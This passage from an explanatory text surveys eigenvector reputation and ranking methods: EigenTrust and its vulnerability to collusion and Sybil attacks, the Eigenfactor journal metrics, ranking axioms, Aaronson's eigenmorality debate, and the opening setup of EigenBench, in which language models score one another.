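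Four years later, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same simulator and measured their effect more clearly, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They used 100 good peers and 5 pre-trusted ones, and set the good peers' error rate at 2%. The table gives the percentage of downloads that were bad, with results for the researchers' own remedy in the last column.

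| Attackers' share of peers | B: ring | C: camouflage | D: spies | D, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| 25% | 7 | 11 | 39 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 22 | 56 | 2 |
| 70% | 15.5 | 25 | 60 | 2 |

A ring must make up 70% of the network to spoil 15.5% of downloads, but a team with spies spoils a larger share with only 10% of the network. EigenTrust therefore copes well with attackers unless they specialise, with some behaving well to earn trust for the others.

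Donato and colleagues first tried running EigenTrust on the reversed network, where each endorsement points back at the endorser. A walker who starts from the pre-trusted peers and follows the reversed endorsements reaches only peers who have endorsed someone honest, directly or through others. Sue and Max have endorsed only each other, so the walker never reaches them and both lose their scores. Attackers can avoid this by also endorsing a few honest peers, which takes very little effort.

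The remedy in the table uses the negative ratings that EigenTrust discards. A peer's badness is the sum of the distrust it receives, weighted by the EigenTrust scores of the peers that distrust it. A peer's dishonesty is the sum of the badness of the peers it has endorsed. If we count only negative balances, Ann distrusts Max and nobody else, so Max's badness equals Ann's score of 0.25. Sue's badness is zero because her files are fine, but her dishonesty is 0.25 because she endorsed Max. The system penalises peers whose badness or dishonesty is too high. Like the hub scores in HITS, dishonesty separately measures the quality of a peer's endorsements, so the system doesn't have to treat good suppliers as good judges.

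When attackers are few, a cut-off at the average penalises many honest peers, although Donato and colleagues could keep such errors below 3% by tuning it. Attackers can also adapt by rating other peers truthfully while still sending fakes. In one test of this strategy, with spies present and attackers making up half the network, the remedy cut the share of bad downloads from 30% to 8%, a large improvement but less complete than the one in the table.

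Peers can also fake distrust, which is a more serious gap. If Sue and Max both claim that Bob sent them terrible files, Bob's badness becomes 0.59, the sum of their scores. Ann has endorsed Bob, so her dishonesty also becomes 0.59, more than twice Sue's. Donato and colleagues left attacks by groups that conspire to discredit honest peers for future work.

### Fake identities

Sue and Max could be the same person. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities and uses them to support each other. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats this as one of three basic threats to reputation systems. The other two are dishonest feedback and whitewashing, which means dropping a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

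Kamvar and colleagues saw that attackers could exploit the 10% chance reserved for newcomers. An attacker can create thousands of peers, use each to send one fake file, and then replace that peer with a new one. The attacker's peers then dominate the pool of unknowns, so most of the downloads reserved for newcomers are fake and real newcomers rarely get a chance to prove themselves. The researchers proposed a defense separate from the scoring formula, which was to require effort to create each identity, for instance by making the user solve a puzzle that a computer could not.

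Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule is safe from Sybil attacks, so a better formula alone is not enough if it treats everyone alike. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so that two members who swap places in the pattern also swap scores. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake identities, with a fake counterpart for every member and every endorsement. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, the top-ranked member's counterpart must get the same score as that member.

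An attacker does not always need to build a whole network. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can stop every attacker from improving their rank, even if each attacker may add only one fake identity. PageRank with evenly spread jumps is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it.

EigenTrust with a pre-trusted set is not symmetric, because the formula treats the pre-trusted peers differently. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but a peer can still manipulate the scores with a second account. Suppose Sue also controls Max's account. If she had no second account and endorsed Ann, she would score 0.18 and Bob would score 0.32. By exchanging endorsements with Max, she raises her own score to 0.32 and lowers Bob's to 0.16. The endorsements she receives from Ann and Bob are the same in both cases.

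In personalised PageRank, all the jumps go to a single member. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, showed that an attacker's best strategy is then to stop endorsing other people, create one fake identity and exchange endorsements with it. More fakes add nothing, since no jumps land on them. When the jumps go to everyone, the best strategy is to create as many fakes as possible, as the builder of a link farm does.

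The exchange raises the member's score because PageRank and EigenTrust count every visit by the random walker, including those when it comes straight back from the fake. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, proposed counting only whether the walker reaches a member before the next jump. A member's endorsements affect the walk only after the walker reaches that member, so members can't raise their own scores by choosing whom to endorse. If all the jumps go to trusted members, creating fake identities doesn't raise their scores either.

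In the example, a walker who starts from Ann reaches Sue before the next jump with probability 0.59, no matter whom Sue endorses. Bob's probability is 0.64, so he is ahead of her again. But Max still gets 0.50, because Sue sends every walker who reaches her on to him. Hitting time stops members from promoting themselves. A spy can still pass standing to accomplices, but no more to any one of them than the spy has.

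Other asymmetric rules measure trust outward from a chosen starting member. The max-flow rule treats endorsements as pipes and scores each member by how much trust could flow to them from that starting member. Fake accounts behind an attacker can receive only trust that already flows to the attacker, so they cannot raise the attacker's score, though according to Loiseau they can still improve the attacker's rank. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from the starting member, prevents both kinds of gain. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which max-flow and a shortest-path rule were worse than PageRank at telling good members from bad when nobody was cheating.

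Protecting each account's score may not be enough. Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can benefit from the combined scores of many fake accounts, even if none of them outranks the original. A thousand accounts that each earn a modest amount of service can drain a network, and max-flow allows this.

All these rules need a starting point that the attacker does not control. EigenTrust gets one from the network's founders. Each peer could instead start from itself, which needs no authority. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman considers this full personalisation necessary for a system that fake identities cannot manipulate. Ann and Bob would then each rank the other peers by walks that start from themselves. Their rankings could differ, so the network would no longer have a single score for each peer.

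## Eigenfactor: scoring journals by their citations

Fake identities are a smaller problem among scholarly journals, because a database company decides which journals its citation index includes. The Eigenfactor metrics use such an index. Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, biologists at the University of Washington, introduced the metrics in 2006 to improve on the impact factor, and developed them with the economist Ted Bergstrom and others. The name combines "eigenvector" and "impact factor".

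A journal's Eigenfactor Score is the percentage of time that a reader following random citations would spend with it. *Nature* had the highest score in 2006, 1.992, so the reader would spend about 2% of the time there. The scores are shares of one total, so a librarian can add them up to value a publisher's bundle of subscriptions. West and colleagues point out that the top five of about 7,600 journals accounted for 8.9% of the reader's time in 2006.

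### From citations to percentages

The calculation starts with a table of citations. For 2006, the entry for journals i and j is the number of citations from articles published in journal i that year to articles published in journal j during the previous five years. The impact factor goes back only two years, which penalises fields where papers take longer to attract citations. Citations in 2006 most often went to two-year-old papers in materials science and three-year-old papers in horticulture.

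The next step deletes every journal's citations of itself and divides each row by its total. This gives a trust matrix T with zeros on the diagonal. Teleportation then works as in PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85, except that the jumps go to journals in proportion to the number of articles they published in the five years. If a is the row of these shares, the formulas, which Franceschet (2010), in *Ten good reasons to use the Eigenfactor metrics*, sets out in full, are

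t = 0.85 tT + 0.15 a
Eigenfactor Scores = 100 tT

The second line passes the scores along the citations once more, this time without jumps. (If some journals cite no others, the first line uses a for their rows, and a final rescaling makes the scores add up to 100.)

Here is a small example with four invented journals. The figure in brackets is the *Annals*' citations of itself, which the calculation deletes.

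| Citations from | to *Annals* | to *Bulletin* | to *Circular* | to *Digest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | (1,000) | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| *Bulletin* | 50 | – | 50 | 0 |
| *Circular* | 160 | 40 | – | 0 |
| *Digest* | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |

The results are as follows.

| | *Annals* | *Bulletin* | *Circular* | *Digest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all articles | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Score before the last step | 39.4 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 3.0 |
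| Eigenfactor Score | 39.2 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 0 |

Nobody cites the *Digest*, so its score of 3.0 came entirely from jumps, and the last step removes that score. The last step also moves the *Bulletin* ahead of the *Circular*, which had received three times as many jumps because it publishes three times as many articles. In a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Carl Bergstrom called this step extremely important for ranking lower-tier journals, whose scores would otherwise depend heavily on jumps.

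Bergstrom also explained there why the team rejected HITS, which gives each journal a separate hub score. A journal would earn a high hub score by citing many papers from *Nature* and *Science*, which is easy and uninformative.

### Self-citations and rings

West and colleagues delete self-citations so that editors have less reason to pad their journals with them. In the example, if the *Annals*' 1,000 self-citations were kept, half of its endorsement would go to itself, and its score would rise from 39 to 57.

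Readers of The Scholarly Kitchen objected to deleting self-citations because a specialised journal may publish most of the work on its topic, so its authors have good reason to cite it. SCImago Journal Rank, a rival score that uses Elsevier's Scopus database, counts self-citations only up to a third of the citations a journal receives.

Deleting self-citations does not remove citations that journals exchange by arrangement. Suppose the journals in a ring cite only each other, and no outside journal cites them. On each pass the ring loses 15% of its score and receives 15% of its share of all articles, so its score settles at that share. The last step of the calculation does not lower this score, because all the ring's citations stay inside it. The ring's score per article therefore equals the average for the whole database. A few journals pull that average up, so most journals score below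 it. In the 2007 data analysed in *Journal influence factors* (Franceschet, 2010), more than three quarters of journals scored below the average article.

Keeping such rings out is mostly up to whoever selects the journals, but the citation network can help find them. Philip Davis, who writes about publishing and has been sceptical of the Eigenfactor, suggested on The Scholarly Kitchen in 2015 that network methods might expose citation cartels that ordinary counts miss.

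### Totals and averages

Other things being equal, a journal that publishes more articles has a higher Eigenfactor Score. The Article Influence Score corrects for this by dividing a journal's share of the reader's time by its share of all articles, so the average article has a score of 1. In the example, the *Bulletin* has 31.1% of the time and 10% of the articles, so it scores 3.11, while the *Annals* and the *Circular* both score just below 1.

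In 2006, *PLoS Biology* ranked 179th by Eigenfactor Score, with 0.089, and 33rd by Article Influence Score, with 9.63. These scores imply that it published about one in 11,000 of the articles and received about one in 1,100 of the reader's visits. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had an Eigenfactor Score of 1.821, close to *Nature*'s 1.992, but it published almost seven times as many articles, so its Article Influence Score was 2.4, compared with *Nature*'s 17.6.

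A librarian deciding whether to subscribe to a journal may care about its total score, while an author choosing where to submit probably cares more about the average. Review articles attract many citations, so journals that specialize in them tend to have high averages. The *Annual Review of Immunology* had the highest in 2006, at 27.5. West and colleagues advise comparing review journals with one another.

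Clarivate, formerly part of Thomson Reuters, publishes both scores in its annual Journal Citation Reports, alongside the impact factor. According to West and Bergstrom, in *A Closer Look at the Eigenfactor Metrics*, Clarivate supplies the citation data and the founders calculate the scores without funding from the company. Eigenfactor scores are awkward to read because thousands of journals share 100 points and most get a tiny fraction of one. Since 2015 the reports have therefore also included a Normalized Eigenfactor, which rescales the scores so that the average journal has 1. In the 2014 figures, *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal, had a Normalized Eigenfactor of 171 and *Nature* had 167, but *PLOS ONE*'s Article Influence was 1.2 and *Nature*'s was 21.9.

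People often confuse the two scores. West and Bergstrom write that if they could change one thing, they would give the name "Eigenfactor Score" to Article Influence, which more people use.

Clarivate's guide to the score, *Eigenfactor*, describes it, with good reason, as a measure of journals and not of individual articles or researchers. West and colleagues cite a 2005 editorial in which *Nature* reported that a quarter of its papers accounted for 89% of its impact factor, so most papers in a famous journal are cited less than its average suggests.

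### Comparing fields

Dividing each row by its total helps fields with short reference lists, such as economics. Economists also take a long time to cite new work and often cite preprints, and all three habits lower the impact factors of economics journals. No economics journal ranked in the top 400 by impact factor, but 31 did by Article Influence, with the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* 15th overall.

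Citation habits also differ within economics. Papers in health economics have longer reference lists than other economics papers and cite newer work. *Health Economics* ranked 13th among economics journals by impact factor but was not in the top 35 by Article Influence.

The figure of 31 economics journals in the top 400 is hard to check, because nobody has an independent measure of how many belong there. But a long reference list doesn't show that a journal is good, so a score that depends less on the length of reference lists is an improvement.

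Franceschet tested the effect more widely, on about 5,300 journals in 20 disciplines. The standard deviation of the disciplines' median scores was 48% of their mean for the impact factor and 31% for Article Influence. For the Eigenfactor Score it was 59%, the highest of any measure he tried, because journal size varies so much between fields. Chemistry journals published an average of 284 articles a year, and law journals 31. So the correction for citation habits works only after dividing the score by the number of articles.

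Some of the remaining variation comes from citations missing from the database, which normalising the rows cannot recover. Franceschet cites earlier work that found the index covered about 80% of the references in molecular and cell biology, but only 27% of those in computer science.

### Does the weighting add anything to counting?

Eigenfactor's extra computation is useful only if its ranking differs from that of a plain citation count. Davis (2008), in *Eigenfactor*, compared the two measures for 165 medical journals, using data from 2006. Eigenfactor Scores and total citations had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, and so did the two rankings. Both measures put the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* first, second and third. Davis concluded that, at least for medical journals, popularity and prestige "appear to provide very similar information".

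The founders replied in *Big Macs and Eigenfactor Scores* (West, Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2010), which listed the price of a Big Mac and the average hourly wage in 22 countries, both in local currency. The correlation is 0.99 because a currency with small units makes both numbers large. Relative to wages, though, burger prices differ greatly between countries. A worker in Denmark earns a Big Mac in seven minutes, while a worker in China needs nearly two hours.

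Journal size plays the same role in Davis's comparison. A journal with more articles gets more citations and a higher Eigenfactor Score, whatever the quality of the articles. West and colleagues estimated that even if Article Influence and impact factor were unrelated, total citations and Eigenfactor Score would still have a correlation of about 0.6 across all journals.

They argued that the better test is the ratio of a journal's Eigenfactor Score to its citations, which cancels out size. The ratio would be the same for every journal if the weighting made no difference, but its standard deviation was 71% of its mean, and social science journals got 49% more score per citation than science journals. Rankings also changed, even among Davis's medical journals. *PLoS Medicine* rose from 62nd by total citations to 31st by Eigenfactor Score, while *Aviation, Space, and Environmental Medicine*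 fell 30 places.

West and colleagues are right about the statistics. Two measures can have a correlation of 0.95 and still differ in ways that an editor or a librarian would care about, and comparing totals makes any two measures look alike.

But journal size alone does not explain Davis's result for medicine. When West and colleagues compared two per-article measures, Article Influence and impact factor, on nearly the same set of medical journals, the correlation was still 0.95. That put medicine in the 90th percentile of 231 fields. The average correlation within a field was 0.85, and in communication it was only 0.48. Davis was therefore right about medicine, at least near the top of the ranking, and right to limit his conclusion to that field.

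Neither side tested the effect of the weighting separately. The Eigenfactor Score differs from a citation count in four ways: it uses a five-year window, drops self-citations, normalises each journal's references, and gives more weight to citations from high-scoring journals. Any of these can change a journal's rank. For example, *PLoS Medicine* launched in 2004, so counting citations to articles of any age favours journals with decades of back issues over it, and a five-year window removes much of that disadvantage. West and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a five-year count would have matched the Eigenfactor even more closely.

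The window also explains one of the largest jumps in their own earlier comparison of economics journals. The *NBER Macroeconomics Annual* ranked 35th by impact factor and second by Article Influence, largely because it had a very good year in 2001, which only the longer window included. In Franceschet's figures for the whole 2007 database, Article Influence also correlated more closely with the five-year impact factor (a rank correlation of 0.90) than with the two-year version (0.84).

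A cleaner test would compare the eigenvector scores with scores from a single pass in which every journal's vote counts equally, keeping the window, the deletions and the normalised rows the same. Without that test, the dispute shows that the Eigenfactor metrics differ usefully from older measures in some fields, but not how much of the difference comes from weighting citations by the standing of the citing journal.

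### The axioms

One can also defend the weighting without data, by writing down requirements, or axioms, that any reasonable ranking should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. *The measurement of intellectual influence* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2004) did this for journals. The resulting rule is Pinski and Narin's total influence divided by the journal's number of articles. It solves t = tT without teleportation and keeps self-citations.

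The rule must ignore journals' names and meet four other requirements. First, the ranking must not change if a journal doubles the number of times it cites each journal. This requirement alone excludes the impact factor. Second, if there are only two journals, A and B, with equally long reference lists, and A cites B twice as often as B cites A, then B must score twice as much as A. Third, the rule must treat small and large sets of journals consistently. Fourth, if a journal splits into two with identical citation patterns, the relative scores of the other journals must stay the same.

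The last requirement helps explain why votes need weights. If every journal had one equal vote, a journal that split in two would get two votes, and the journals it cites would gain. With eigenvector scores, each half gets half the original journal's score, so their votes together count as much as before.

For web pages, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, proved a similar theorem using only the order of the pages and the pattern of links, with no arithmetic in the axioms. They also start by requiring that names make no difference. Three more axioms describe how importance passes along links:

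- A page can hand its vote to a committee of new pages that all link to the pages it linked to, and the order of the original pages stays the same.
- Two pages with the same outgoing links, and no incoming links from the same page, can merge without changing the order of the others.
- If several equally ranked pages link only to a go-between, which links to the same number of pages, one can remove the go-between and connect the two groups directly, one to one.

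Under the fifth axiom, a page that adds a link to itself moves ahead of any page it was tied with, and the order of the other pages does not change.

The proof takes any two pages and removes the others step by step, using changes that preserve the order of the two under the axioms, until only those two and some identical pages connecting them remain. If one of the two has fewer routes back to itself, adding self-links to it until the network is symmetrical makes the two equal, so that page must have ranked lower before. Any rule that obeys the axioms therefore gives the same order as PageRank.

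Both theorems apply only to networks in which every member can reach every other, and to scores without teleportation, so neither supports PageRank or Eigenfactor as people actually use them.

The self-link axiom is also hard to accept as a requirement of fairness, because it makes voting for yourself help, which designers of reputation systems try to prevent. Altman and Tennenholtz note that where a network forbids self-links, one can replace the axiom with a version in which the page adds a new page and the two link to each other. Sue used this trick with Max's account in the EigenTrust example.

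In *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence* (2004), Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, found a similar weakness in the theorem about journals. In his example, two journals of equal size cite each other heavily, and each has half the score. Then a third journal of the same size arrives, and its editor publishes almost nothing but papers that cite it. Suppose it cites itself 199 times and the first journal once, and the first journal cites it once. The rule now gives each of the three journals a third of the score. Serrano proposed a further axiom, that a journal with almost no links to the rest should not get a large score, and showed that no rule can satisfy it together with the other axioms.

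Eigenfactor solves this problem by deleting self-citations. The third journal's score falls to about 0.5% because its 199 citations of itself no longer count. But if the same editor ran a second journal, the two could cite each other and bring the problem back.

Two other reasonable requirements also conflict. The first is that a member with more or higher-ranked endorsers should rank higher, and the second is that the order of two members should depend only on how their endorsers' ranks compare. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) proves that no general rule satisfies both. PageRank breaks the first, because an endorsement from a page with a score of 0.4 and ten links is worth 0.04, while one from a page with a score of 0.1 and a single link is worth 0.1.

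None of the axioms concerns what a citation means. Serrano imagines two journals that cite each other equally often. The first cites the second to build on its work, while the second cites the first only to point out mistakes. The rule gives them equal scores. The rule also misses work so influential that people no longer cite it. Serrano observes that economists use Nash equilibrium all the time but rarely refer to the original articles.

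## Eigenmorality: scoring players by whom they cooperate with

A citation may be praise or criticism, but in some games each move clearly helps or hurts the other player. In a June 2014 blog post, *Eigenmorality*, Aaronson proposed using such moves to score how moral the players are. He defined a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. The definition is circular, but he had learned from Kleinberg's work on HITS that linear algebra can resolve this kind of circularity.

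Tyler Singer-Clark, a student Aaronson had advised at MIT, wrote the code for a senior thesis project. In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, Singer-Clark (2014) presented the result as a method of moral analysis and did not argue for any one moral view.

### Credit goes to the cooperator

Every player starts with the same credit. On each pass, a player gains credit for cooperating with others, and gains more if those others have a lot of credit themselves. Write C_ij for how far player i cooperates with player j, and m_j for player j's score. The final scores then satisfy

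λ m_i = C_i1 m_1 + C_i2 m_2 + … + C_in m_n

where C is the cooperation matrix and λ is the eigenvalue, which need not be 1 here.

Eigenmorality raises a player's score for cooperating with others, whereas PageRank raises a page's score for receiving links. The eigenmorality rule is closer to the chess scores that Landau studied, except that players earn credit by cooperating instead of by winning.

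Philip White, a reader of the blog, at first missed the reversal. He objected that PageRank measures popularity, and that if he cooperates with someone, he should become more moral, not the other person. Singer-Clark replied that the formula already works that way. White later suggested that the opposite rule would measure power, since a powerful person is someone other powerful people cooperate with.

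The reversal also means that C cannot be a trust matrix, because equal scores for everybody would then solve the equation. The rows of C are therefore not rescaled to a common total, so a player who cooperates with more people can earn more credit.

### The tournament

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the iterated game, the same pair plays many rounds, so players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of this game between computer programs around 1980. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

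Singer-Clark ran a similar tournament and set C_ij to the share of rounds in which program i cooperated with program j. He and Aaronson then defined two scores:

- Eigenjesus uses these shares as they are, from 0 to 1. Scores are never negative, so cooperating never costs anything, though it earns more with a good partner than with a bad one.
- Eigenmoses stretches the shares to run from −1 to 1, so that a player who always defects against another has an entry of −1. Scores can now be negative. Cooperating with a player whose score is negative loses credit, and defecting against that player earns it.

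Aaronson illustrated the difference with a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber. One might praise her for loving him despite his crimes, or blame her for rewarding them.

Under eigenjesus, the program that always cooperates came first, the one that always defects came last, and tit-for-tat finished in the middle, below its more generous variants. Under eigenmoses, the winner was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat came sixth, always-cooperate fell below the median, and always-defect came last again.

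Aaronson thought these results matched intuition pretty well. The test was fairly easy, since under eigenjesus always-cooperate must come first and always-defect last, whatever the other programs do. Always-defect also came last under eigenmoses, which is better evidence because the mathematics did not guarantee it.

A smaller tournament shows where the two scores differ. *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a page in the manual of the Axelrod software library for these games, scores four programs. One of them, the grudger, cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. Each row gives the share of rounds in which one program cooperated with each of the others and with a copy of itself.

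| | Cooperator | Defector | Tit-for-tat | Grudger | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Tit-for-tat and the grudger each cooperated with the defector only in the first of 200 rounds, while the cooperator did so in all of them. Under eigenjesus the defector scores zero, so the cooperator earns nothing for cooperating with it, and the cooperator, tit-for-tat and the grudger tie. Under eigenmoses the cooperator loses points for cooperating with the defector, while tit-for-tat and the grudger gain points for defecting against it.

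*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) later listed both scores among its measures for a tournament in which language models played against 240 older strategies, but its tables report only simpler figures, such as how often each strategy cooperated.

### The 98% and the 2%

Aaronson himself supplied the best-known counterexample. In it, 98% of players are always kind to each other and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to each other and cruel to the 98%. Most people today would side with the minority, or at least not blame it more than the majority. But both scores rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

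In a group of 100 players, with 98 in the majority and 2 in the minority, everyone starts with one credit. Under eigenjesus, each majority member has 98 credits after the first pass, one for each player they are kind to, and each minority member has 2. After the second pass they have 9,604 and 4, and the minority's share keeps shrinking towards zero. Under eigenmoses, players also lose credits for cruelty, so after the first pass each majority member has 98 − 2 = 96 credits and each minority member has 2 − 98 = −96. Every later pass multiplies both scores by 100, so they stay equal in size and opposite in sign.

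The weighting causes only part of this result. A plain average of each player's cooperation would already give the majority 98% and the minority 2%, because it counts how many players each one cooperates with, regardless of whether a refusal was provoked. Weighting by standing then removes the minority's remaining credit.

Peter Erwin, another commenter, said that the formula measures something like in-group solidarity multiplied by group size, and concluded that well-disciplined armies must be among the most moral institutions. His description of the formula is exactly right for eigenjesus when there are two groups that never cooperate with each other. Sixty players who cooperate with one another half the time multiply their credits by 30 on each pass, while forty who always cooperate with one another multiply theirs by 40, so the smaller group ends up with all the credit. In PageRank without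 teleportation, by contrast, two isolated groups keep the totals they started with.

The Eigenmoses equation still holds if every score changes sign, so a solution in which the minority is good and the majority evil is just as valid mathematically. The majority gets positive scores only because the calculation starts by giving everyone equal credit, so the larger group outweighs the smaller one on the first pass. If the groups were equal in size, everyone would have a score of zero after that pass.

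One commenter, AdamT, defended the result by arguing that Gandhi, Jesus and the Dalai Lama would all tell an oppressed minority not to answer cruelty with cruelty. The formulas do reward that advice. If the 2% are kind to everyone while the 98% go on persecuting them, the minority scores about 2% more than the majority under eigenjesus and 4% more under eigenmoses. But these gaps are small, and one can agree that the minority should not retaliate and still think that people who torment the harmless deserve a much larger penalty.

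### Who started it

The computer scientist Luca Trevisan raised probably the most damaging objection in the thread. Members of a crime syndicate are loyal to each other and prey on everyone else, who refuse to cooperate with them. Their cooperation matrix can be identical to that of a persecuted minority. Any formula that uses only the matrix must therefore give the two groups the same scores, whichever eigenvector it uses. Aaronson told another reader that the second eigenvector would pick out the minority as a separate cluster. That would show that there are two camps, but not which of them is in the wrong.

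Trevisan thought the missing information was the order of events. If a man gropes a woman and she punches him, neither has been nice to the other, but they are not equally to blame. Aaronson agreed and proposed a new definition, in which a moral agent starts defecting only against agents it has good reason to believe are immoral.

This handles Trevisan's case but makes the calculation much harder. As one reader noted, each player would need a separate matrix for each moment, recording what that player knew about everyone else, and a player who met a stranger could justify almost any move by a prior belief. Ilya Shpitser, another commenter, doubted that timing would be enough, because he expected very different moral stories to have the same description in any language as simple as a list of moves.

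Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also criticised the scores for ignoring who defected first and for leaving out the random errors that real players make. Their main objection was that a player's morality depends on who else is in the tournament. They considered strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, and averaged measures such as the long-run rate of cooperation over every possible opponent of that kind. A strategy then has the same score whoever else is playing. But because the average weights all opponents equally, it loses Aaronson's idea that kindness to good people should count for more. The equal weighting is also a choice, much like spreading PageRank's jumps evenly.

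### Two readings of a consensus score

The 98% raise the question of what any score built from endorsements measures. It could measure something the consensus itself creates, such as prestige. If a whole profession looks up to a surgeon, no later discovery could show that the surgeon lacked prestige. Or the consensus could be evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how often the surgeon's patients recover.

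Reputation also fits the first reading. Trustworthiness, in the sense that matters to someone downloading a file, requires the second, because whether a file is genuine doesn't depend on who vouches for it. If Max's high score in the EigenTrust example made him trustworthy, Ann would have no reason to complain about the bad files he sent her.

Whether links make a page important or only indicate that it is depends on what "important" means. If an important page is one that gets a lot of attention, then links are part of what makes it important. But people who search the web want useful pages, and spammers do not make a page more useful by pushing it up the ranking. Testing TrustRank against one person's judgement of what was spam only makes sense if "important" means useful. A commenter on Aaronson's post made the general point that PageRank estimates a page's importance rather than defining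 it, and that the same should go for any measure of morality.

A journal's influence is closer to prestige, since a journal that nobody noticed could not be influential. But citations are an imperfect record of influence, as Serrano's example of the uncited Nash equilibrium showed, and they don't show whether the articles are correct.

Kindness fits the second reading. Ninety-eight people who approve of each other's cruelty are still cruel. Their agreement would be good evidence about who is kind if they could recognise kindness and made their mistakes independently. But they share a prejudice, so their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Cooperation is also weaker evidence than a stated opinion, because people may cooperate with a bully out of fear.

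On the first reading, eigenmorality is hardly about morality. One commenter replaced "moral" with a made-up word and defined a Foovian as a person who cooperates with other Foovians and refuses to cooperate with non-Foovians, a definition that fits any tribe. Aaronson did not intend this reading, and protested when readers took him to mean that the majority is always right. He claimed only that, within a tournament, an improved version of the score should be able to pick out the moral players roughly as intuition would, which makes intuition the standard for judging whether the score succeeds.

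### Plato's objection

In the same year, the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Goldstein published a similar idea in *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato visits Google's headquarters and a programmer called Marcus tells him that crowdsourcing can settle moral questions. According to Curator Magazine's *Plato at the Googleplex*, Marcus calls his invention the Ethical Answers Search Engine, or EASE, and would trust it more than any person, himself included. As Aaronson describes the scheme, millions of people judge moral questions and one another's judgements, and the most reliable judges are those whom other reliable judges consider reliable. EASE therefore uses people's opinions, whereas Aaronson's scheme uses players' actions. EigenBench, which Aaronson's post inspired, also uses opinions.

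Goldstein told Big Think that Plato would be interested in crowdsourcing but very much against using it for ethics, because he had little faith in the ethical opinions of the masses. Marcus partly answers this by giving some people's opinions more weight than others'. He has no answer to Plato's other objection, that choosing one of the many possible versions of PageRank for his search engine is already a moral choice, so the result cannot be the ultimate ground of morality.

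Singer-Clark's tournament supports Plato's view. Letting the matrix entries range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 moved the always-cooperate strategy from first place to the lower half of the table. The right range depends on whether one ought to punish wrongdoers, which no calculation on the matrix can settle.

Aaronson accepted the objection but thought it proved less than it seemed to. He argued that Google's engineers also need some prior notion of importance to design their ranking and check its results, so the ranking can't be the ultimate basis of importance, but that it was still useful enough to change civilisation within a few years.

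One commenter identified a weakness in the comparison with Google. Google's users can tell whether a search helped them, and Google can adjust the ranking accordingly, but there is no comparable authority on morality. This is a serious problem for disputed questions such as abortion, but less so for a tournament of simple programs, where most people would agree on which ones behaved badly.

Singer-Clark gave a different defence in the comments, arguing that when an explicit formula leads to a terrible answer, one can trace it to the mathematical step responsible, then either change the formula or reconsider the intuition. The discussion of the 98% went much like that. Few people could accept the formula's answer, and Trevisan traced the problem to information that the matrix leaves out.

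How useful these ratings are also depends on why people give endorsements. In his post, Aaronson also imagined an "eigendemocracy", in which the opinions of widely trusted experts would carry extra weight in political decisions. A commenter, Rahul, pointed out that Google benefited from links people had made for their own reasons. If a trust network existed only to settle political questions, people could choose the outcome they wanted and then declare trust in whichever experts supported it. Aaronson agreed and admitted that he had no very good answer. Singer-Clark's tournament avoided the problem because nobody had written the programs to earn a high morality score.

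## EigenBench: turning models' judgements of each other into scores

In the prisoner's dilemma, players either endorse each other or refuse to with every move. Web links are just as easy to use, because each has a definite target and a program can count them. Language models leave no such record when they answer questions. To learn how one model judges another's answer, someone has to ask it, and the reply is text about a single answer to a single question.

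EigenBench therefore needs a stage that PageRank and EigenTrust do not. It collects thousands of these replies, infers the trust matrix from them, and finally runs ordinary power iteration on the matrix. Chang and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### Models, constitution and scenarios

A run starts with a population of models, each consisting of a language model and an optional persona, such as an instruction to follow the principles of Taoism. The same language model can enter several times under different personas, and each persona applies both when the model answers and when it judges. The main run used eight models from 2025 without personas, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

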